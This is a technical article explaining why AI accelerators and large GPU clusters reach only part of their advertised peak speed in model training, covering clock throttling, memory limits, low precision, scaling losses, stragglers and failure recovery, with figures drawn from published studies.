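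The effect in the post's title has the same cause. When the data are predictable, as in a matrix full of zeros, fewer transistors switch, so the chip uses less power and can keep a higher clock speed. A benchmark that uses such data will overstate how fast real training runs.

The A100 seems to have lost less speed this way than the H100. It could sustain 1,305 MHz at its power limit in a standard supercomputer benchmark, or 93% of its maximum clock, according to *peak FLOPS*, a page of notes on supercomputing. The workload differed from the H100's, so the comparison is only rough.

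Software can change the clock speed too. In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) profiled the training of Llama 3 8B on eight of AMD's MI300X GPUs. They found that the reduced clock speed was the largest single cause of the gap between theoretical and actual speed. A newer version of the PyTorch code that splits the model among GPUs raised the average clock speed by 20% to 25% with almost no change in power. They suspect that the newer version used memory more steadily, which left more power for the clock.

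### Advertised and achievable speed

Some engineers therefore measure an achievable peak, the highest speed a chip reaches on any matrix multiplication. AMD does this for its own GPUs. *Posts by Evan Masters* reports that the gap between advertised and achievable speed has widened on modern chips. In October 2026, AMD added a third figure, the average speed over a fixed set of multiplications chosen before the test. This average should be closer to the speed a user will see, because nobody can pick the most favorable matrix size afterwards.

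Outsiders have run similar tests. *gpu_benchmark*, by the GitHub user mag-, lists the fastest matrix multiplication found on each of several GPUs. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* times all the large matrix multiplications in one layer of a five-billion-parameter model on a B300, and the speed is easy to calculate from those times. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an independent test of the MI300X.

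| GPU | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Measured (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 | 989 | 854 | 86% | mag- |
| H100, standard version | 989 | 821 | 83% | mag- |
| H100, PCIe card | 756 | 500 | 66% | mag- |
| B300 | 2,250 | 1,463 | 65% | NVIDIA (calculated) |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 788 | 60% | mag- |
| GB200, 50 minutes without pause | 2,500 | about 1,375 | about 55% | Pedersen and colleagues |
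| MI300X | 1,307 | 620 | 47% | *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* |

The GB200 figure comes from the chip's own activity counters, so it includes a little padding.

The standard H100 reached 821 trillion FLOP/s, or 83% of its peak, so 74% is not a fixed ceiling. That rate requires a clock of at least 1,519 MHz. One multiplication at the matrix size that gave this result takes less than a millisecond, so a short test may have ended before the chip settled at a lower clock. The matrices' size and contents could also explain part of the difference. The PCIe card has about half the standard version's power limit, which probably explains why it reaches a smaller share of its own, lower peak.

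One MI300X result is 27% higher than the other. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* attributes the lower one to immature software. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, tested these chips for five months and concluded that the MI300X's on-paper specifications did not represent its real performance. At the time, an estimate that assumed the same utilization on AMD and Nvidia chips would have overstated the performance of AMD's.

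### Waiting for memory

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from its memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs an operation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses it to find the highest speed an operation can reach, as in OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*:

**attainable FLOP/s = the lower of (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth) and peak FLOP/s**

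The limit rises with intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays flat. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* calculates where it flattens for the NVL version of the H100, which has a 16-bit peak of 835 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.9 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the peak by the bandwidth gives about 214 FLOPs per byte, and below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits the speed.

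A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, has an intensity far below what the peak requires. Each pair of 16-bit numbers takes up four bytes and needs two FLOPs, so the intensity is 0.5 FLOPs per byte, as JAX's *All About Rooflines* calculates. Memory therefore limits a dot product on the H100 NVL to 1.95 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.2% of the peak.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ FLOPs. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes in 16-bit format, so the intensity is n/3 FLOPs per byte. At n = 4,096 the intensity is 1,365, well above the threshold. Memory becomes the limit only when n is below about 640.

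In a model's layers, the number of tokens matters as much as the size of the matrix. For T tokens and a p × q matrix of parameters, the intensity in 16-bit format is 1 / (1/T + 1/p + 1/q), which is always less than T. This limit is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which split tokens among experts. If a GPU processes 8,192 tokens and the router sends each one to 8 of 256 experts, each expert gets 256 tokens on average. With expert matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, as in DeepSeek-V3, the intensity is about 221, barely above the H100 NVL's threshold. Developers can raise the intensity by gathering tokens for each expert from many GPUs, but then the GPUs have to exchange more data.

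Memory doesn't always reach its advertised speed either. *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* (Chen and Patel, 2026) measured about 6.6 trillion bytes per second on a B200 with one common copy instruction, compared with the about 8 trillion NVIDIA advertises.

### Operations with little arithmetic

The roofline explains why operations such as normalization and activation functions took 39% of BERT's running time. Their arithmetic intensity is so low that memory bandwidth limits their speed, so faster tensor cores don't help.

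Kurzynski and colleagues found much the same with Llama 3 8B, where matrix multiplications took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. The two results are not quite comparable, because the 60% excludes the matrix multiplications inside attention, which they counted separately. They also didn't use the more advanced tools for merging small operations, which would have reduced the time spent on memory traffic. FlashAttention, for example, merges the operations in attention so that intermediate results stay on the chip instead of going to memory and back, and its developers reported a 7.6-fold speedup of that step.

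An accelerator loses some time in the gaps between operations. In the Llama tests, these gaps and the parameter update took about as long with small batches as with large ones. Small batches spread that time over fewer tokens, which is one reason speed was about 30% lower with one sequence per GPU. The same effect probably contributed to the 1% MFU in the single-GPU tests.

### Matrices that don't fit the hardware

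Padding incomplete tiles with zeros usually adds only a few percent to the work for large matrices. Even a matrix that divides evenly into tiles can need padding, because recent NVIDIA GPUs often process tiles in groups, and every group must be full. If the tiles are processed in pairs and a matrix is exactly 15 tiles high, the GPU calculates 16, which is 7% more work.

Large models rarely lose much to padding because developers choose dimensions that suit the chips. In the Llama tests, Kurzynski and colleagues could detect this loss in only one operation, at the smallest batch size and sequence length.

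A tile can also be too small to keep a tensor core busy. On the B200, Chen and Patel found that instructions working on 64 rows reached at most half the peak speed, while those working on 128 rows came close to it. Narrow tiles are slow too, because even the small, fast memory beside the tensor core can't supply data quickly enough. In one of their examples, the arithmetic takes 32 clock cycles but fetching the inputs takes 48, so the tensor core is idle a third of the time.

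Those near-perfect speeds came from tests that queued hundreds of instructions at once. Real programs usually have one to four in progress, and with four the speed reached only 78% to 80% of the peak.

### Why lower precision makes a high percentage harder

Halving the number of bits per value usually doubles the peak, but only the large matrix multiplications get faster. According to NVIDIA's tutorial, the company's software still runs attention in 16-bit whatever format the other layers use, and normalization and activation functions don't speed up either.

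Smaller number formats speed up the multiplications themselves by less than they raise the advertised peak. Numbers in the smallest formats cover such a narrow range that each small block of them needs a scaling factor, which the chip has to load and apply. Pedersen and colleagues multiplied large matrices on a GB200 and found that FP8 was 1.84 times as fast as 16-bit and NVFP4 was 3.4 times as fast, compared with theoretical speedups of two and four times.

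Training software must also convert numbers to the smaller format before each multiplication. NVIDIA timed its B300 with and without this step. The shares of peak below are calculated from those times, using peaks of 4,500 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit and 13,500 trillion for 4-bit.

| Format | Speedup over 16-bit, multiplication only | Share of peak | Speedup with conversion | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
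| BF16 | 1.00 | 65% | 1.00 | 67% |
| MXFP8 (a type of FP8) | 1.83 | 59% | 1.42 | 47% |
| NVFP4 | 3.48 | 38% | 1.98 | 22% |

Conversion takes away almost half of the 4-bit format's speed. The smallest multiplication in the layer's forward pass ran only 1.2 times as fast in NVFP4 as in 16-bit.

The effect on a whole run is larger still. If these multiplications take 60% of the time in 16-bit format and NVFP4 makes them 1.98 times as fast, the whole run speeds up by a factor of 1.42. The peak rises sixfold, so an MFU of 40% falls to about 9%. Better software can recover some of this loss. Hu's 4-bit run on GB200s was about twice as fast overall as the 16-bit version.

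### An illustrative budget for one chip

Multiplying the losses gives a rough ceiling for one H100 training in 16-bit format. The illustrative values below are chosen to fit the measurements above and do not describe any particular run.

| Factor | Little tuning | Careful tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, as a share of its maximum | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Share of cycles in which tensor cores work during multiplications | 0.85 | 0.93 |
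| Share of the work that is not padding | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Share of time spent on matrix multiplications, including attention's | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| **MFU** | **42%** | **62%** |

The factors aren't fully independent, so multiplying them probably overstates the total loss a little. A chip that often waits for memory uses less power and can run at a higher clock between waits.

The higher figure fits the best results fairly well. The GPT-3 benchmark reached 54% on 128 H100s, which also had to exchange data. Hagemann and colleagues reached 70.5%, which is above the ceiling, but they used A100s. Replacing the 80% clock in the budget with the A100's 93% raises the ceiling to 72%.

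The GB200's ceiling may be lower. If it sustains only 55% of its peak on multiplications alone, the last two factors in the right-hand column would reduce utilization over a whole training step to about 46%. Hu's 43.6% for Llama 3 on GB200s would then be close to the limit, although it looks mediocre beside the A100 results. This estimate depends on one set of tests, and a GB200 with better cooling or a higher power limit might do better.

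A ceiling of about 60% also means that a low MFU leaves less room for improvement than the advertised peak implies. With a ceiling of 62%, an H100 running at 25% MFU could realistically become about two and a half times as fast, not four times.

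## Why does utilization fall as clusters grow?

The losses inside a chip are much the same whether it works alone or alongside 10,000 others. But chips in a cluster also spend time exchanging data and waiting for each other. When engineers divide the same work among more chips, communication and waiting take up a larger share of each training step, so utilization falls.

A simple model of the length of a step shows why:

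**step time = W / (n × s) + exposed communication + waiting**

W is the number of FLOPs in the step, n is the number of chips, and s is the speed of each chip while it is calculating. Exposed communication is data transfer that leaves the chips with nothing to calculate. A transfer that runs alongside calculation adds little or no time to the step. Waiting is the time a chip is idle because another chip is still working.

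When a fixed amount of work is split among more chips, only the calculation time shrinks in proportion. Suppose the chips reach 60% of their peak while calculating, and a step consists of 20 seconds of calculation and one second of communication and waiting. The MFU is then 60% × 20/21, or 57%. With four times as many chips, the calculation takes five seconds. If communication and waiting still take one second, the MFU falls to 60% × 5/6, or 50%.

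In the model, s is constant. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) supports this assumption with measurements on a single GPU and on models split 16, 32 and 64 ways. Utilization during calculation was about the same in all four cases, as long as the part of the model on each GPU and the microbatches (small portions of a batch) stayed the same size. Shrinking either one usually lowers s, because the matrices get smaller.

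### Which transfers cost time

Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that, on Meta's clusters, how long GPUs wait for communication depends on how engineers split the model. Tensor parallelism needs an exchange within every layer, and the next calculation usually can't start without the result, so engineers keep these exchanges among GPUs with the fastest links. Pipeline and expert parallelism can do part of their communication during calculation. Data parallelism moves a lot of data, but most of the transfer can happen during calculation.

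Larger clusters also have longer connections with less capacity. In Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs, the delay is 7 times as long between racks as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones of a data centre, and 30 times as long between buildings. In Meta's Llama 3 network, the links between zones had only about 14% of the capacity needed for all GPUs to send at full speed. Meta raised this to about 36% for its later clusters. It also wrote new communication software, which shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12% compared with NVIDIA's standard library.

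### Strong and weak scaling

In strong scaling, engineers add chips but keep the model and batch size the same, so each chip does less calculation per step. In weak scaling, they increase the model or batch size in proportion to the number of chips, so each chip does the same amount as before. In the example above, weak scaling would keep the calculation time at 20 seconds and the MFU at 57%.

Enlarging the batch is the easiest way to keep chips busy, but beyond a certain size it does little for the model. Each step relies on an estimate of the gradient, and a larger batch makes that estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is good enough, extra tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe this with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

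**improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + b_noise / b)**

Here b is the batch size and b_noise is the critical batch size, around which returns start to diminish. If the critical size is four million tokens, a batch of that size achieves 50% of the largest possible improvement, and a batch of 16 million achieves 80%. The larger batch uses four times as many tokens for 1.6 times the progress, so each token contributes only 40% as much, a loss that a few extra points of MFU can't offset.

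The critical batch size rises as a model improves, so developers often increase the batch during training. Meta raised it from 4 million to 16 million tokens while training Llama 3.1 405B. But the critical size rises slowly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, while a more optimistic estimate from DeepSeek is close to the cube root. With 1,000 times the compute, the batch could therefore be 3 to 10 times as large. A developer would need 1,000 times as many chips of the same kind to finish in the same time. Even if the model were 30 times larger, as common scaling rules suggest, each chip would have only a tenth to a third as much work per step.

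Strong scaling is therefore closer to what developers face, and Jiang and colleagues call it the more realistic test for the same reason.

### ByteDance's tests on up to 12,288 GPUs

Jiang and colleagues measured strong scaling with a 175-billion-parameter model on A100s, using both ByteDance's MegaScale and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Each step covered 6,144 sequences on the larger clusters but only 768 on the smaller ones, because the GPUs there didn't have enough memory for more.

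| GPUs | Sequences per step | Sequences per GPU | Megatron-LM step (seconds) | Megatron-LM MFU | MegaScale step (seconds) | MegaScale MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 3 | 40.0 | 53.0% | 32.0 | 65.3% |
| 768 | 768 | 1 | 15.2 | 46.7% | 11.5 | 61.3% |
| 1,024 | 768 | 0.75 | 11.9 | 44.7% | 8.9 | 59.0% |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 2 | 29.02 | 48.7% | 23.66 | 59.1% |
| 6,144 | 6,144 | 1 | 14.78 | 47.8% | 12.21 | 57.3% |
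| 8,192 | 6,144 | 0.75 | 12.24 | 43.3% | 9.56 | 54.9% |
| 12,288 | 6,144 | 0.5 | 8.57 | 41.2% | 6.34 | 55.2% |

When the number of GPUs rose from 3,072 to 12,288, MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2% with MegaScale and from 48.7% to 41.2% with Megatron-LM. Quadrupling the GPUs still made training 3.7 times as fast with MegaScale and 3.4 times as fast with Megatron-LM.

Jiang and colleagues give MegaScale's total speed on 12,288 GPUs as 2,166.3 petaFLOP/s, which would be an MFU of 56.5%. This is probably a misprint for 2,116.3, because the published step time and tokens per second both imply an MFU of 55.2%.

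The step-time model describes these results fairly well. Fitting it to the runs on 3,072 and 12,288 GPUs gives a fixed cost of about 0.57 seconds per step for MegaScale and 1.75 seconds for Megatron-LM. With those values, the model predicts the step times on 6,144 and 8,192 GPUs to within about 4%. Between 3,072 and 12,288 GPUs, the fixed cost rises from 2% to 9% of MegaScale's step time and from 6% to 20% of Megatron-LM's.

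The table also allows a comparison of cluster sizes at equal work per GPU. With 0.75 sequences per GPU, Megatron-LM reached 44.7% MFU on 1,024 GPUs and 43.3% on 8,192. With one sequence per GPU, its MFU was a point higher on the larger cluster. Most of Megatron-LM's fall therefore came from giving each GPU less work, and cluster size itself mattered little. MegaScale lost about four points in both comparisons, so some of its overhead grew with the cluster. It had less exposed communication than Megatron-LM, which may have made other delays easier to see.

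The loss was larger in a later test on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, which covered a wider range of GPU counts. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports a strong-scaling efficiency of around 80% for a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs, in experiments that started at 32, so each GPU was about a fifth slower than at the small end of the range. The engineers found that the software made many small transfers. Each transfer has a fixed delay, and these delays added up even where the network had spare bandwidth.

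### Idle time in the pipeline

Part of the fixed cost in ByteDance's tests is easy to calculate. With pipeline parallelism, the GPUs with the last layers have nothing to do at the start of a step until the first microbatch reaches them. At the end, the GPUs with the first layers finish the backward pass last, while the others stand idle. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. As a share of the time spent calculating, it is:

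**(p − 1) / (v × m)**

Here p is the number of pipeline stages and m is the number of microbatches that each copy of the model processes in a step. Each stage can hold several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, and v is the number of groups per stage. Smaller groups let the first microbatch reach the last stage sooner, but they require more transfers.

For the 175-billion-parameter model, p was 8 and v was 6. The calculation goes as follows:

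1. Each copy of the model used 64 GPUs, because every layer was also split across eight of them. There were 48 copies on 3,072 GPUs and 192 on 12,288.
2. Dividing 6,144 sequences among the copies gives 128 sequences each on the smaller cluster and 32 on the larger one.
3. If each microbatch is one sequence, the bubble grows from 7 / (6 × 128) = **0.9%** to 7 / (6 × 32) = **3.6%**.

This alone would lower MegaScale's MFU from 59.1% to 57.5%, about 40% of the actual fall. It accounts for 1.3 points of Megatron-LM's 7.5-point fall, or about a sixth.

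Communication probably accounts for much of the rest. When the copies of the model combine their gradients, each GPU receives about two numbers for every parameter it holds, almost regardless of how many copies there are. With four times as many GPUs, each one therefore exchanges about the same amount of data but has only a quarter as much calculation to overlap with the exchange. MegaScale overlaps more of its communication with calculation than Megatron-LM does. In ByteDance's tests on 256 GPUs, overlapping the two raised MFU from 53.3% to 59.5%.

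Engineers can also shrink the bubble by changing the schedule. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe one that postpones calculating the parameters' gradients, which no other stage needs, until a stage would otherwise be idle. This can remove the bubble completely with 2p − 1 microbatches, or 15 for an eight-stage pipeline, but it needs about twice as much memory.

When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, MFU fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384. Meta attributes the drop to the smaller batch for each copy of the model, which it needed to keep the total batch at 16 million tokens. With twice as many copies, each one processed 16 sequences per step instead of 32.

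The pipeline had 16 stages. If each stage held eight groups of one layer, the finest division possible for this model, and each microbatch was one sequence, the bubble would have grown from 5.9% to 11.7%. That would lower an MFU of 43% to just under 41%, so the bubble could explain the whole fall. Meta's lowest figure, 38%, has a different cause. It comes from a later stage of training, also on 16,384 GPUs, that used much longer sequences.

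### Waiting for the slowest machine

In most large training runs, every GPU has to finish its part before the next step can begin, so one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Jiang and colleagues noticed the problem when identical jobs on ByteDance's large clusters ran at different speeds. Tests of matrix multiplication on single GPUs showed no obvious differences between machines, so the researchers built a tool to time each part of the training code on every machine.

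About 0.5% of the machines were substantially slower during training. Some took about 10% longer than the rest for the same forward pass in repeated experiments, which suggested a hardware problem. Removing the slow machines raised MFU by about 0.7%. The forward pass is about a third of the calculation, so a 10% delay could have lengthened each step by about 3%. The gain may have been smaller than that because the other GPUs were already waiting for something else during part of the delay.

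Slow machines are easy to miss in small tests. If 0.5% of machines are slow and each machine has eight GPUs, a 256-GPU job has only about a 15% chance of including at least one slow machine. A 12,288-GPU job would include seven or eight on average.

A second problem was that ByteDance's MFU gradually declined during long runs, although the times for the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update stayed stable and the network did not slow down. The delay came at the end of each step, when the GPUs combined their gradients, because some started this exchange later than others. Different GPUs were late at different times, and the gaps grew as training went on.

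Jiang and colleagues traced the gaps to irregular pauses in the forward pass. One cause was garbage collection, in which a program stops briefly to clear memory it no longer needs. A short pause on one machine does little harm, but when thousands of machines pause at different moments, the whole cluster waits for each one. After the engineers changed or removed the code responsible, MFU no longer declined significantly.

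GPUs spend some time waiting for each other even when all the machines are healthy. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) timed about 300,000 exchanges between GPUs during the fine-tuning of four language models. They used groups of four or eight A100s, H100s or H200s. The GPUs had equal work but reached the same exchange hundreds or thousands of microseconds apart. In groups of eight, waiting for the last GPU took nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time.

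The last GPU to finish changed from one exchange to the next, so replacing a bad machine would not have helped. Devraj and colleagues attribute 78% of the waiting to small differences in how long the same matrix multiplications took. They suspect that the GPUs' constantly changing clock speeds caused these differences. Holding the clock speeds constant reduced the waiting but slowed training by up to 14%.

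### Larger clusters with little loss

Utilization barely fell in several tests, mainly because each chip kept a similar amount of work. Google tested models on 64 to 2,048 TPU v4 chips. In one series, the model grew in proportion to the number of chips, from 32 billion to a trillion parameters, and MFU stayed level or rose, remaining between 45% and 56%. Larger models have larger matrices, which helped offset the extra communication.

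In a harder series, Google increased the model's size only in proportion to the square root of the number of chips, from 18 billion to 101 billion parameters. MFU was still between 44% and 50%.

Korthikanti and colleagues kept the model at 530 billion parameters and enlarged the batch instead. They went from one copy of the model on 280 GPUs to eight copies on 2,240, with eight times as many sequences per step. Each step took 1.3 seconds longer, which lowered MFU from 56.0% to 54.2%. The extra time went to combining the gradients of the eight copies, which the software did not overlap with calculation. Korthikanti and colleagues expected that overlapping the two could remove almost the entire loss.

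The batch grew from about 0.6 million to 4.6 million tokens, which is still an ordinary size for a large model. Another eightfold increase would have brought it to 37 million. Utilization stayed high largely because the batch started small, so the same approach would not work indefinitely.

Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance saw the difference between the two kinds of scaling with the same software. When they enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of GPUs for a 530-billion-parameter model, Megatron-LM's MFU fell by only 1.6 percentage points as the cluster grew to 11,200 GPUs, and MegaScale's speed grew almost in proportion to the cluster. At the largest size, each batch held about 23 million tokens.

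Weak scaling, in which the batch grows with the cluster, doesn't prevent every loss of efficiency. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes weak-scaling tests of a 220-billion-parameter model on the Aurora supercomputer. Efficiency dropped by 3% between 384 and 768 GPU tiles (each of Aurora's GPUs has two) and by about 10% beyond a thousand, then stayed at around 90% up to 12,288 tiles. It followed a similar course when the developers forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens, so uneven use of the experts was not the cause.

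In NVIDIA's tests on GB300s, a newer system, Fan and colleagues measured both kinds of scaling. Under weak scaling, where the batch grew with the cluster, speed fell 2% when the cluster tripled, from 1,079 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 4,096 GPUs to 1,060 trillion on 12,288. Under strong scaling, with the batch fixed at 12,288 sequences, speed fell 8% when the cluster only doubled, from 1,156 trillion on 6,144 GPUs to 1,060 trillion on 12,288.

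With sequences of 8,192 tokens, even the fixed batch held about 100 million tokens, more than six times as many as Llama 3.1 405B's. Smaller batches would give each GPU less computation to overlap with communication, so a real run on this many GPUs could lose more utilization.

### How large could an efficient run be?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried to calculate where these losses become unavoidable. They simulated three-month training runs and searched for the fastest way to divide each one among GPUs. They defined the end of efficient scaling as the point where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. This happens at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a dense model on H100s in groups of eight, and at about 7 × 10^28 FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model.

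At an MFU of 40%, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 6.5 million H100s for three months, hundreds of times more GPUs than any of the tests above used. The estimated limit assumes nearly perfect software and hardware, and real systems can become inefficient much earlier. Megatron-LM's MFU on 12,288 GPUs was already below 80% of its value on 256.

Utilization falls as clusters grow because larger training runs don't add enough work that can be done in parallel. Some of the extra compute goes into more layers and training steps, which have to run one after another. Engineers therefore have to split each layer's matrix multiplications into smaller and smaller pieces to keep all the GPUs busy, until moving the data takes longer than the calculation.

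H100s reach this point slightly earlier than A100s, which are estimated to reach it at 3 × 10^28 FLOP for a dense model. The H100 calculates much faster than the A100, but its memory and network connections haven't improved as much.

Past this limit, adding GPUs still speeds up training, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization would typically be inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. If it follows the cube root, doubling the cluster lowers utilization by about a fifth but still makes training almost 60% faster.

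A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay of each operation however little data it involves. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives it in a few steps:

1. A model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens, so with a batch of B tokens it needs 20N / B steps.
2. Each of its L layers has two blocks of matrix multiplication, and each of these needs a forward and a backward pass. If each pass takes at least t seconds, a step takes at least 4Lt.
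3. The whole run therefore takes at least 80NLt / B seconds.

With 120 layers, a batch of four million tokens and a delay of nine microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. The largest model that can be trained in three months has about 400 trillion parameters and needs about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding GPUs would not help, because the delays occur one after another. The maximum compute grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to minimum step time, so doubling the batch size would allow a run with four times as much compute.

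These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about batch size. If the critical batch size grows as quickly as a study by Zhang and colleagues suggests, Epoch AI estimates that efficient scaling ends at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. With DeepSeek's even more favourable estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get 3 × 10^33. Because the range is so wide, 10^28 is best treated as a warning that depends on one set of assumptions.

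Other assumptions make the estimates too optimistic. The simulated GPUs never fail and run at constant speed, so the model omits the slow machines and irregular delays that ByteDance found. It also omits the data movement that attention requires and assumes that the router always spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Developers also often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which means more steps for the same compute.

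### Larger groups of fast connections

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, last revised 13 November 2024) uses a server with eight H100s as its standard case. NVIDIA's newer systems connect 72 GPUs with NVLink, its fastest connection. The paper's simulations of better networks show how much such changes could help. The table gives the run size at which efficient scaling ends.

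| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Shorter delays and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

For a dense model, fast connections throughout the cluster raise the limit about 20-fold, and shorter delays raise it fivefold. Both together raise it 2,500-fold, because when only one bottleneck is removed, the other soon takes over. A group of 72 GPUs is only a small step towards the third row.

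The benefit is still large for transfers that stay within the group. In NVIDIA's test system, each GPU had 900 billion bytes per second of bandwidth inside its 72-GPU group and 100 billion to the rest of the cluster. Fan and colleagues' method stores each matrix of parameters in parts on several GPUs, and each GPU collects the full matrix shortly before using it. They show that the time for the calculation, divided by the time for the transfer, is roughly:

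**2 × tokens × bandwidth / (bytes per parameter × calculation speed)**

The number of tokens a GPU must process to hide the transfer of a matrix doesn't depend on the matrix's size, because a larger matrix takes proportionally longer both to send and to use. At 16 bits per parameter and the 1,463 trillion FLOP/s calculated earlier for NVIDIA's B300, a GPU needs about 14,600 tokens to hide a transfer over the slower network, but only about 1,600 within the fast group. GPUs in a larger fast group can therefore each process a smaller share of the batch before communication slows training.

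Devraj and colleagues found that making these groups larger lengthens the wait at each exchange, because the last GPU is likely to arrive later. Extra bandwidth doesn't shorten that wait. Their statistical model predicts that the average wait grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the group's size, which would make it about twice as long for 72 GPUs as for eight. To keep communication below 12% of the step time, a 72-GPU group would need 3.3 times as much bandwidth per GPU as standard simulators predict.

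They calculate that enlarging the group from 72 to 144 GPUs would cancel the communication time saved by doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 trillion bytes per second. This is an extrapolation, because waiting was measured only in groups of at most eight GPUs. A version of the model fitted to four GPUs did, however, predict the variation in calculation times on a 128-GPU job.

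## How much of a cluster's time goes into training at all?

The losses described so far all happen while a training step is running. A cluster also loses time when no step is running, because a machine has failed or the software is starting up, and some of a company's chips may have no training job at all. News reports tend to call all of this "utilization", but it helps to separate three quantities:

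- MFU is the share of peak speed that the chips in a run achieve while training steps are running.
- Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on steps that the developers keep.
- Fleet utilization is the share of peak speed that all of an organisation's chips achieve over a period, including chips with nothing to do.

For a company that only trains models, a simple multiplication links them:

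**fleet utilization = MFU × goodput × share of chips in use**

Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and has 6,000 of them in training runs at any time. If the runs have a goodput of 90% and an MFU of 40%, fleet utilization is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 22%. The fleet does as much useful arithmetic as 2,160 chips would at peak speed. The company's training software could still be among the best in the industry, since 40% is a good MFU for a large run.

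### Why large clusters fail so often

In pretraining, one failed chip usually stops the whole run, because the other chips need its results. If each chip fails at the same average rate, doubling the number of chips halves the time between interruptions:

**time between interruptions = GPU-hours per interruption / number of GPUs**

Meta's report on Llama 3 lists 466 interruptions to training over 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would run for almost six years between interruptions. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware.

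The table applies a rounded rate of one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours to clusters of different sizes. The last two columns show the goodput if each interruption wastes 25 minutes or 5 minutes.

| GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Goodput, 25 minutes lost each time | Goodput, 5 minutes lost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 260 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 49 hours | 99% | 99.8% |
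| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 86% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 17% | 83% |

If failures are independent, a run on 1,024 GPUs has about a 61% chance of getting through a day without an interruption, while a run on 16,384 GPUs has about a 0.04% chance. A run on 100,000 GPUs would therefore be almost impossible with a recovery procedure that is adequate for a small cluster, unless the software could continue without the failed machines.

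Meta reported an effective training time of more than 90%. Some kind of interruption occurred every 2.8 hours, so each one must have taken up less than 17 minutes on average.

The rate of interruptions varies between clusters. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of pretraining on 6,144 GPUs, or one per 29,000 GPU-hours. Per GPU, that is almost twice as often as Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. Reflection AI's later fixes included adjusting alert thresholds, which suggests that some of the stops may have been false alarms rather than hardware failures.

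### What a restart costs

After a failure, training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. The run loses the time needed to detect the failure and restart, plus the work done since the checkpoint.

ByteDance's engineers trained a model on more than 10,000 GPUs for several weeks and had to restart more than 100 times. Jiang and colleagues still report an effective training time of over 90%, which they calculate as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, divided by the total time.

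Every machine in this run sent regular status messages to a central program. If a machine reported an error or stopped sending messages, the program paused the job, tested all the machines, replaced the faulty ones and reloaded the checkpoint. It handled over 90% of the faults without human help. Detection and testing took less than 10 minutes on average, and the run caught up with its earlier progress within another 15. One hundred restarts of 25 minutes each would take about 42 hours, or 6% of a four-week run, which is consistent with the reported figure.

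Restarts would have taken much longer with the original software. Before training can begin, the GPUs must set up the groups in which they exchange data. With Megatron-LM, this took 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, partly because every GPU repeatedly had to wait for all the others. ByteDance's engineers removed most of these waits and cut the time to under five seconds on 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000. At the old speed, the setup alone would have added 29 hours to 100 restarts on 2,048 GPUs.

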